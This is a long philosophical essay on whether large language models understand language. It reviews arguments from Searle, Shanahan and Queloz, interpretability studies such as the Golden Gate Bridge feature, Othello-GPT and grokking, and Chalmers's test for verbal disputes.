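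The philosophers chose originality as one of their own criteria, and some of them said in interviews that models could only splice existing ideas together. If they still say so after rating the model's answers as at least as original as the professors', they need to explain what they mean by originality and why their ratings did not capture it. The ratings are compatible with the objection that models lack lived experience, because they measured the quality of texts, and someone can consistently think that a text is excellent and that whatever produced it understood nothing. The objection is also an old one. Hubert Dreyfus and other philosophers were already criticising AI for lacking a body and a life in the world in the 1960s and 1970s. But if understanding Kant requires having lived a human life, no written answer could show that a model understands him, and philosophers who believe this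 should say so before they read the answers.

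## What can be learned from inside a model

A model's answers often don't show how it reached them, so people on both sides of the debate now study the network itself. Recognising the redescription fallacy leaves open what method a model learned for predicting the next word. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, compares prediction with sight. If the brain turned out to see by continually reducing its own errors, a person looking at a cup would still see the cup, and reducing errors would be how they did it. Similarly, a network might predict words by understanding them, or it might have found a simpler method.

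### Why the process matters

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and others at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They had given it unfamiliar problems, drawing on the tests psychologists use with people and animals. The philosopher Grzankowski objects that when a child passes such a test, we can infer that the process behind it is probably like an adult's, because we already know that their brains are much alike. We can infer something similar about a crow, though with less confidence. We have no such background knowledge about GPT-4, and it was trained on a large part of the internet, so it might have passed by mimicry.

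In Grzankowski's view, a system is more than a mimic if its internal states guide its behavior because of what they mean. A patient who kicks the doctor in revenge may move just like one whose leg jerks when the doctor taps his knee, but only the first kicks because of something he thinks. Following Dretske, Grzankowski holds that a network could have such states if training kept them because of what they indicate.

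Looking inside a model can make its correct answer less impressive. If a sentence begins with John and Mary going shopping and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the small language model GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues found that some parts of the network detect names that have occurred twice, others suppress those names, and others copy the name that is left. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process. Someone competent in English would use the facts that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves. A person skimming the sentence might well use the same trick, but would also have a better method available.

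In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman asks whether models ever do more than look up stored answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so a system that answers questions unlike any it has encountered is probably not using a table. But its success does not show what it is doing instead. Yetman imagines that Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from work, yet she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to work in her town. If she had come home without them, she might still have had a good map, because roadworks could have blocked every route. Yetman concludes that no behaviour is a sure sign of an internal representation, so researchers have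 to find the internal state, alter it and see what changes. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether having representations amounts to understanding.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz draw conclusions about understanding, starting from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections. A concept connects the many ways one thing can appear, knowledge of the world connects things with one another, and a principle connects many separate facts. They look for each of these inside networks.

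### A concept inside Claude

People can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by its name in dozens of languages, or as the orange bridge in San Francisco. A model that has the concept should treat all of these as the same thing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They could not simply look for a bridge neuron, because each neuron takes part in representing many things. Instead they trained sparse autoencoders, like the one that Solinsky and Pakhomov used to find features for plural nouns but on a far larger scale. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

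x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number that says how active the feature is. Training penalises the autoencoder both for inaccuracy and for using many features at once. The largest one had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active for any one token.

One feature was most active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. To check that it was specific to that bridge, the researchers took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each one fitted the description. Text that strongly activated the feature fitted well. The feature was also active, but more weakly, for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco. When the researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese,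 Russian and Greek, this feature was on average the most active. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

Anthropic reports that its researchers then set the feature to ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually replies that it has none, but this time it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

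Another feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives better evidence of a concept, because it responds to something that no single word names. It became active when a program contained the misspelled variable "rihgt", whether in Python, C or Scheme. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence about directions, but it did respond to a program that divided by zero. So it seems to track mistakes in code, not typing errors. When the researchers forced it to a high value, Claude predicted an error message for a correct program. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output of a faulty program as if the mistake had been corrected.

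Later work has found features that are just as broad. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study in which Tarng and colleagues examined a feature for eyes. The feature responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen.

The names of these features can still be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, praises the work but objects that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that weak ones may be partly noise. That is reasonable, but the name still describes only part of what the feature does. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept comes up. Forcing a feature to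 ten times its maximum shows that it can control what Claude talks about, but because this never happens in normal use, it is weaker evidence of how Claude uses the feature in an ordinary conversation.

There are also doubts about the autoencoders themselves. The ones Templeton and colleagues trained may leave up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Beckmann and Queloz also list problems others have found, such as one concept splitting into several features. In 2025 Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Finding an interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a concept. If changing the feature changes the model's behaviour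 as predicted, as with the mistakes in code, the result is much harder to explain as an artefact.

### Facts, and a board nobody showed the network

A model that has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge may also store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, followed by a step that processes each token's vector separately. According to Beckmann and Queloz, factual recall happens mostly in this second step. When the direction for the bridge is active in a vector, the step's weights can add the direction for San Francisco, which later layers can use.

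Merullo and colleagues found a vector for capital cities that often worked for different countries. This suggests that the model has a general operation for retrieving a capital, not just a list of links between countries and their capitals, though it must have other ways of finding one too.

Facts like these stay the same while a model reads a text, but a person following a story or a game has to keep track of changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could do this with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds which square.

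The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained it again without any game that began with that move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On a test that included such games, its error rate was still 0.02%.

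They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. Next, they altered the activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the alteration reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

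Kenneth Li, the lead researcher, has compared this to a crow that listens at the window while two friends call out their moves, and then starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

A sceptic could reply that the first probes were themselves small neural networks and might have worked out the board from scattered traces. Simpler probes, which look for a single direction in the activations, had failed. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model in which an expert could detect a jet stream even though nothing in the program stands for one. But the simpler probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models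 of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network doesn't record whether a disc is black or white. It records whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". To change a disc's owner, the researchers only had to add a vector:

x′ = x + αd,

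where d is the direction for "mine" or "yours" on that square and α sets the size of the change. This left 0.10 errors on average. Grzankowski notes that the discovery resembles the debate about whether a toad's brain state represents flies or small dark things. Experiments can narrow down what a state represents, even if they can't decide between every pair of candidates.

Othello-GPT's internal board explains only part of how it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network increasingly often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. When few empty squares are left, it may be enough to check which of them have the right neighbours. Yet altering the internal board late in the game still changed the moves as predicted, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network appears to use both methods. In 2024 Lin and colleagues described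 much of its computation as a collection of local rules. One rule updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has gone and favour squares near the edge towards the end.

A network can use many local rules to keep an accurate record of the board, just as a clerk can keep accurate accounts by following a hundred special instructions. The local rules in Othello-GPT therefore don't show that it has no model of the board, as some people think. They are better evidence against the stronger claim that the network had discovered the short definition of a legal move that people learn in a minute.

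Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven larger or differently designed models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard report recovering the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and they found that the models' internal states were very similar to one another. The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, failing at least a fifth of the time on championship games even with all the training data. Models first trained on ordinary text usually did no better than those that started from random weights, and often did worse.

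The study shows that the original finding did not depend on one small network. It does not show that an ordinary language model tracks the world in the same way, because the researchers trained each of these models only on Othello for the task. The similarity between the models also does not settle what their states are about, as Landau and Keren pointed out in another case.

Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Bender and Koller can reasonably reply that the list of moves in Othello completely determines the board, which a short program could work out, whereas a conversation about coconuts does not determine where the coconuts are or what the speakers want. Othello-GPT does refute the more general idea that training on sequences can produce only a record of which items tend to follow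 which.

### From a table of sums to a rule

Around 2021, a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The network had long since memorised its training examples and seemed to have stopped learning, but by the end of the run it could also solve problems it had never seen. Researchers call this sudden change "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues worked out what happens in one case, which Beckmann and Queloz explain in detail. Nanda's group trained a transformer with a single layer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network was trained on only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all its training examples right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy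 on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

By examining the weights, the researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turns a number a into the angle

θₐ = 2πka / 113,

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle goes round the circle. The network stores the angle as its sine and cosine. It then combines two numbers with the formulas that students learn in trigonometry, such as

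cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

Since a full turn brings an angle back to where it started, the network never has to subtract 113. To choose an answer, it gives every candidate c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

With k = 1, the scores are too close together. For 55 + 71, the correct answer 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 score about 0.998. With k = 2, these neighbours drop to about 0.994, but 69 and 70, on the other side of the circle, now score about 0.998. The network solves this by adding up the scores for five values of k. Each wrong answer scores low for at least some of them, so 13 has clearly the highest total.

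To find out when the rotation method developed, the researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. In some tests they removed the parts that did the rotations, to see how well the network did from memory alone, and in others they removed everything else. The rotation method had been forming gradually, well before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came when training cleared away the memorised answers, which happened because the researchers had added a penalty for large weights that favoured compact solutions. Without something that favoured such solutions, the networks did not reliably switch from memorising to the rotation method.

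Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. It has replaced a collection of facts with the principle that connects them, and it can apply the principle to new cases. The network certainly did more than memorise, but the example of the pocket calculator showed that a compact method is not enough for understanding. Unlike the calculator, the network found its method without a programmer, which is impressive. But it cannot say why the method works or use the idea elsewhere, since it can only output a number from 0 to 112.

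### What larger models do

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic could trace many of the steps a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, took to answer a particular question. Some of their findings resemble those from small networks. Claude judges when a line of text is nearly full by comparing the number of characters so far with the usual line length. It makes this comparison by rotating its representation of one relative to its representation of the other. In the same year, Kantamneni and Tegmark published evidence that several language models add ordinary numbers partly with trigonometry.

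Larger models are less tidy, though, and can combine several partial computations to reach one answer. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is around 92, while others determine that it must end in 5 or in 95. No pathway is sufficient alone, but together they give 95. Similarly, when Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less so.

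Beckmann and Queloz call such a system a "motley mix" of mechanisms, including general methods, rough estimates and memorised text. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues partly separated these mechanisms by identifying weights that matter only for a few particular inputs. Removing these weights made a model much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This counts against the simplest version of the view that models only retrieve what they have stored, though it also shows that they do some retrieval.

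A model can contain a good method and still give a bad answer. Several studies from 2025 found that language models have a circuit that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. But when the premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions", other mechanisms that respond to the content can override this circuit, and the model may reject a valid argument. People, too, are more easily persuaded by an argument whose conclusion they already believe. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts, but think that people can notice and override them, and that people try to explain as much as possible with few principles. They conclude that a long run of correct answers justifies less trust in a model than in a person, because we can't tell from the answers which mechanism produced them.

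Parallel mechanisms also make experiments harder to interpret. Yetman compares the problem to a house that burns down when a kitchen fire and a lightning strike happen at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, though both were burning it. If researchers remove a state from a network and its output doesn't change, another mechanism may have produced the same output instead. Researchers can address this by running the model on the same input many times and removing different combinations of states, which they could not do with a living brain.

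### Truth and negation

If researchers could find the state in which a model records whether a sentence is true, they could check whether the model believes what it says. They have trained probes to find this state, and some appeared to work well. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on a 2023 version of the language model LLaMA. Yetman reports that the probes correctly sorted six sets of true and false statements between 72% and 97% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to worse than guessing.

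A probe for truth should not fail on negated statements, because anyone who knows that "Paris is in France" is true also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect something else that went along with truth in the original statements. For example, they might have detected whether the words in a sentence usually appear together, which "not" hardly affects. Training the probes on some negated statements too did not solve the problem.

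Yetman thinks the probes still found something, because a state that correlates with truth carries some information about it. This is correct, but carrying information is enough only for the loosest notion of representation. The probes did not find a record of truth in LLaMA, but it may still have one. The result also shows that probes can use shortcuts just as models can, so researchers who want to know whether a model understands a sentence have to test their probes as skeptically as they test the model.

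### Whether structure and causal role are enough

The best of these experiments show that a network contains organised internal states, and that changing them changes its behaviour in ways that make sense. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what else understanding requires. Grzankowski says that if Othello-GPT's states guide its predictions because they represent the board, we have a "real spark of intelligence", though not necessarily an intelligent player. He leaves open what the states represent. The network never had contact with a physical board, so they may represent something more like the abstract board that all games of Othello have in common.

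Searle would not be persuaded by any of this. The man in the Chinese room could do Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, and some of the numbers he wrote down would track the discs. Changing those numbers would change the moves he passed out, yet he would have no idea that he was playing a game. Defenders of the systems reply would say, as they did about Chinese, that any understanding should be looked for in the whole system rather than in the man. They can now make that reply more specific by pointing to the numbers that track the board, but this gives Searle no new reason to accept that tracking the board in this way is understanding.

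The findings matter more to someone who thinks understanding is an ability, because a network's inner workings help predict how far that ability extends. A network that adds by rotating angles will get unfamiliar sums right, while one that has memorised a table will not. For Fenoglio, understanding depends on a speaker's position among people who can hold it to account, and nothing found inside a network could supply that. None of these experiments tested whether a model is conscious, so they don't bear directly on that question.

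Even people who agree that understanding is an ability may disagree about a model whose logical circuit is sometimes overridden. One view is that understanding is an underlying competence, so the model understands which conclusions follow but sometimes performs badly, like a good mathematician who is tired. Another is that understanding requires the better method to control the answer most of the time, in which case the model understands less than its best circuit suggests. With a complete record of the network's calculations, researchers could count how often the circuit is overridden, but they would still have to decide how often that can happen before the model no longer counts as understanding.

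## How much of the disagreement is about words

Two people could agree about how often a model uses a worse method when it has a good one, and still disagree about whether the model understands. In that case, they may disagree only about what the word "understand" means.

The philosopher William James told a story about such a disagreement. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them, and a group of people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Making this distinction settles the argument.

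Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, starts from this case. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if the parties disagree about what some word in it means, and the dispute arises wholly because of that. People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so he also offers a practical test:

1. Forbid the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
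3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Chalmers would have them call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a substantive disagreement. If they agree about that and about how valuable each kind of freedom is, they were arguing only about the word "freedom". A dispute over the same sentence can therefore be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another.

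*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* reserves "context" for the wider setting, including the world people live in, and uses "co-text" for a passage's numerical relations to other pieces of text. People who disagree about whether a language model understands context may all accept that it processes co-text.

### One answer, six questions

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Poland, and it answers "Warsaw". One observer says it understood the question, and another says it didn't. If they stop using the words "understand", "grasp" and "comprehend", they may still disagree about at least six things.

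| Question | Kind of dispute | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model cope with new variants? | Empirical | Researchers who expect it to fail far from its training examples, and those who expect it to generalise |
| Does an internal state carry the information and cause the answer? | Empirical | Interpretability researchers, about particular models and methods |
| Can that state be in error? | Mostly conceptual | Coelho Mollo and Millière, who say training can make this possible, and Egan, who treats content as a convenience |
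| Does "Warsaw" refer to the city? | Conceptual | Stone and Stojnić, who think chatbots' words have their ordinary meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny it |
| Can it be held to what it says? | Partly conceptual, partly about values | Fenoglio, and people who think that defending and withdrawing claims is enough |
| Is there experience? | Disputed | Chalmers, who thinks this is a further question about any system, and Dennett, who did not |

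A tester could check whether the model handles new variants by asking the question in Polish, or by asking which city would be the capital if the Polish parliament moved it to Kraków. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, recommend rewording each test question and putting it to a model several times, because a single output is a poor measure of what the model can do. The observers may still argue about how many mistakes are too many. If they agree on the error rate and have no practical decision to make, that argument is probably about the word "understand".

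Experiments can also show whether an internal state causes the answer, as the capital-city vector experiment did for many countries. Ellie Pavlick, whose group helped to find that vector, described a demanding standard for saying that a network has a concept in an interview with Potts and Alic (2022), *Podcast episode*. The network must pass behavioural tests, a probe must find the concept in its activations, the same probe must work across many instances, and removing what the probe found must change the output. When one of her students studied networks that play the board game Hex, the probes for useful concepts improved as the networks played better, but the group found no evidence that learning the concepts had caused the better play.

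If the model answers "Kraków", everyone will agree that the answer is wrong. Whether an internal state was also wrong depends on what makes a state capable of error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* mentions an undemanding view, which says it is enough that other people can judge how a system applies a concept. On a stricter view, the state must have the function of representing the capital. Experiments can help establish what training selected a state for, but they can't show which view is right.

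Even if a model has a state that represents Warsaw as Poland's capital, that state may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) finds it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they know what the capital of France is and knowledge is a kind of belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone can suppose for the sake of argument that Kraków is Poland's capital without making a mistake. So to show that the model's state is a belief, researchers would have to show that it should be judged by whether it is true.

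The dispute about reference might be partly about words. One could distinguish meaning by convention from meaning by intention and let each side keep its own notion. But the two sides would still disagree about whether convention is enough to make a sentence true or false.

If a schoolbook publisher relies on the model and prints "Kraków", people may disagree about whether the publisher or the model's developer should be held responsible, and about whether future institutions should give artificial systems any responsibility of their own. These disagreements are about values. Fenoglio also claims that a system without such responsibility cannot understand. If the word "understand" is forbidden, this could be restated as the substantive claim that the model's words have no meaning of their own.

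The test works least well for experience. Chalmers imagines two people who agree about everything else concerning mice but not about whether mice are conscious. If we forbid "conscious", they will talk about whether mice have experiences, and if we forbid that too, they will soon be unable to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks this may be because the concept is too basic to express in simpler terms, not because the dispute was verbal. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and suggests that some disputes about what people morally ought to do are similar. Philosophers disagree even about whether the dispute over consciousness is verbal, since Dennett thought that once we know what a creature can distinguish, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty.

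Two people who agreed on all six answers probably wouldn't still have a real disagreement about whether the model understands. For that, "understanding" would have to be bedrock too, and people who deny that models understand usually say that something else is missing, such as experience, a connection with the world or success in unfamiliar cases. Chalmers thinks that few disputes are bedrock, and that once people agree on everything else, "But which of these is *really* understanding?" is a question about how to use a word.

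Much of the public argument is probably partly about words. The 2022 survey that divided NLP researchers almost evenly let each respondent define "understand". *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) nevertheless describes the result as half the field attributing understanding to language models and the other half calling it an illusion. Some respondents on opposite sides may have disagreed only about what the word means. But Searle and Dennett had a substantive disagreement, because even if they had agreed on a definition, they would still have disagreed about what experience, if any, running a program can produce.

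### Four attitudes to the word

Pavlick thinks that asking whether a model has meaning, "yes or no", misdirects the conversation. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, she says she wants to give a precise account of the behaviour that needs explaining. Once researchers have one, she considers it "kind of moot" whether they call it "meaning" or "representation". In the podcast, Chris Potts asked her whether understanding requires anything more than passing very hard tests with the right internal causal model. She was unsure, but said "the empiricist in me says no". She would even accept that a model without a nose could smell if it had the right causal structure, since we can't verify one another's experience of smelling either.

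Researchers who take this attitude still have to decide which behaviour to explain and which causal model is right, and the disputed word may influence those decisions. Pavlick expects people to argue about whether what a network does "really counts" as negation, much as psychologists argue about crows. She can reply that researchers don't have to choose a single standard. They can say that a model meets one theory's criteria for understanding and fails another's, and let others decide which theory they care about. That is a sensible way to report experiments, but a court or a hospital would still have to decide which criteria to use.

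Van Dijk and colleagues draw on Dennett's intentional stance and would keep the word "understand" where it is useful. A user who thinks a model has confused Warsaw with Kraków knows what to tell it next. Engineers landing a rover on Mars would find a physical model more useful than talk of what the rover wants. On this view, whether to attribute understanding depends on how useful the attribution is to us, not on whether mental states are actual properties of the system. They also draw on Richard Rorty's idea that talk of mental states is justified if it helps a community achieve its goals.

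The obvious objection is that a false belief can be useful. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots impersonating dead relatives might give people some consolation. A widower may be happier if he thinks such a chatbot understands his grief, but his happiness is no evidence that it does. They could answer that a good attribution of understanding must also predict what the system will do, and they say that scientists may reasonably demand more, such as a simple explanation that fits other accepted theories. These requirements exclude many comforting illusions, but they also allow one community to be justified in saying that a model understands while another is justified in denying it. If the two communities mean different things by "understands", then under Chalmers's test they would stop using the word and say what each has found.

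In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommends caution in saying that language models "know" or "think" things. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple chatbot. Both say Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking and wants to tell her something, and he could check a map or ask someone else. The bare language model inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing any fact about the world beyond the rhyme. He doesn't mind people saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody takes that seriously, but chatbots are so convincing that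 people might take such words seriously when they are applied to them.

Van Dijk and colleagues raise an objection much like the one Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. To answer a question about the capital of the Netherlands, for instance, a model may use both the grammar of the question and a learned relation between the country and Amsterdam. *The role of philosophical thinking in understanding large language models*, a LessWrong post, makes the related complaint that "next-token prediction" explains very little about how ChatGPT wrote a complete story when prompted with only the word "story".

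In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets some of his earlier wording and replies that he never meant that chatbots are *just* predictors and so cannot have beliefs. When he wrote that they don't literally have beliefs, he meant that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them where it would be for a person. He thinks the word fits best when someone looks at the world and changes what they say as a result. A simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and report back. A system that can see, search the web or control a robot comes closer, so we need less caution in describing it. By that standard, an agent that corrects "Kraków" after checking the Polish government's website is a better candidate for having beliefs than the chatbots of 2022.

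In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, a set of slides for a talk, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz says he thinks "understanding" is a metaphor when applied to language models. He gives the example "the motor complained". Listeners work out which features of complaining apply to a motor, and they don't conclude that it has a grievance. We say a person understands when they see connections, handle new cases and grasp principles, and we then draw conclusions about their trustworthiness, responsibility and consciousness. When we apply the word to a model, we have to find out which of these conclusions still follow. Queloz thinks that people who say models understand notice what carries over from the human case, while people who deny it notice what doesn't, and that neither side recognises that the concept is being adapted to something new.

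But researchers and journalists who say that models understand language often mean it literally, according to Shells and Pebbles' *We will know less and less what it means to be human* (2024). It adds that metaphors mislead once people forget that they are metaphors. Floridi and Nobre argue in *Anthropomorphising machines and computerising minds* (2024) that AI researchers have borrowed so much vocabulary from other fields that they now describe computers as if they were brains with psychological properties. Queloz himself, writing with Pierre Beckmann in *Mechanistic Indicators*, says that some models' internal organisation can justify attributing understanding to them in a "non-metaphorical" sense.

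Queloz's slides suggest an answer to this objection. A metaphor can gradually become an ordinary meaning, as "memory" has for computers, and people can notice the metaphor again when it causes trouble. "Understanding" could therefore become a literal description of a model that has found the principle behind many facts, even if no one had shown that the model is responsible or conscious. Queloz's two positions would then be compatible, but the word's literal meaning would be narrower for machines than for people.

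### What would be lost without the word

Some verbal disputes have serious consequences, even though, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Chalmers mentions arguments about what counts as torture, where the choice of word can change people's attitude to an act. A disagreement about what "understanding" requires could likewise affect whether an operation goes ahead, because doctors must usually make sure that a patient understands the operation before the patient can consent to it.

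We also use the word "understand" to decide whom to trust. If a new colleague understands how a drug works, we expect her to notice when a patient shouldn't take it, even if nobody has taught her about that case. Queloz argues that calling everything a model does "statistical pattern-matching" omits information we need, because it doesn't distinguish patterns that reflect how a subject works from coincidences. A hospital choosing between two models would need words for that difference, and those words would bring back part of the concept of understanding. *Exploring novel figurative language to conceptualise Large Language Models*, a research poster, likewise finds both "reasoning" and "autocomplete" inadequate and calls for better terms. The hospital might manage with "reliable in unfamiliar cases", which implies less about consciousness, but Queloz is right that it would need more than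 "pattern-matching".

When people are deciding who is responsible for a mistake, the word "understand" can do more harm than good. If an employee understood a company's refund policy and ignored it, the company can reasonably blame the employee. A manager who says a chatbot understood the policy may seem to be shifting the blame to the chatbot. Without the word, the manager would have to say who tested the chatbot and who decided to let it approve refunds.

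Moral concern depends mainly on whether a model has experiences, and a verdict on whether it understands could mislead people about that. If they hear that a model understands suffering, they may conclude that it can suffer, while hearing that it understands nothing may convince them that nobody needs to ask. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, argues that researchers should define understanding separately from subjective experience. This would make understanding easier to study, but people would have to stop treating it as evidence of an inner life, which may be difficult because the two have always gone together in humans. Shanahan expects that we may have to live with these systems for a long time before we learn how best to talk about them, and that familiar words may change their meaning or new ones may appear.
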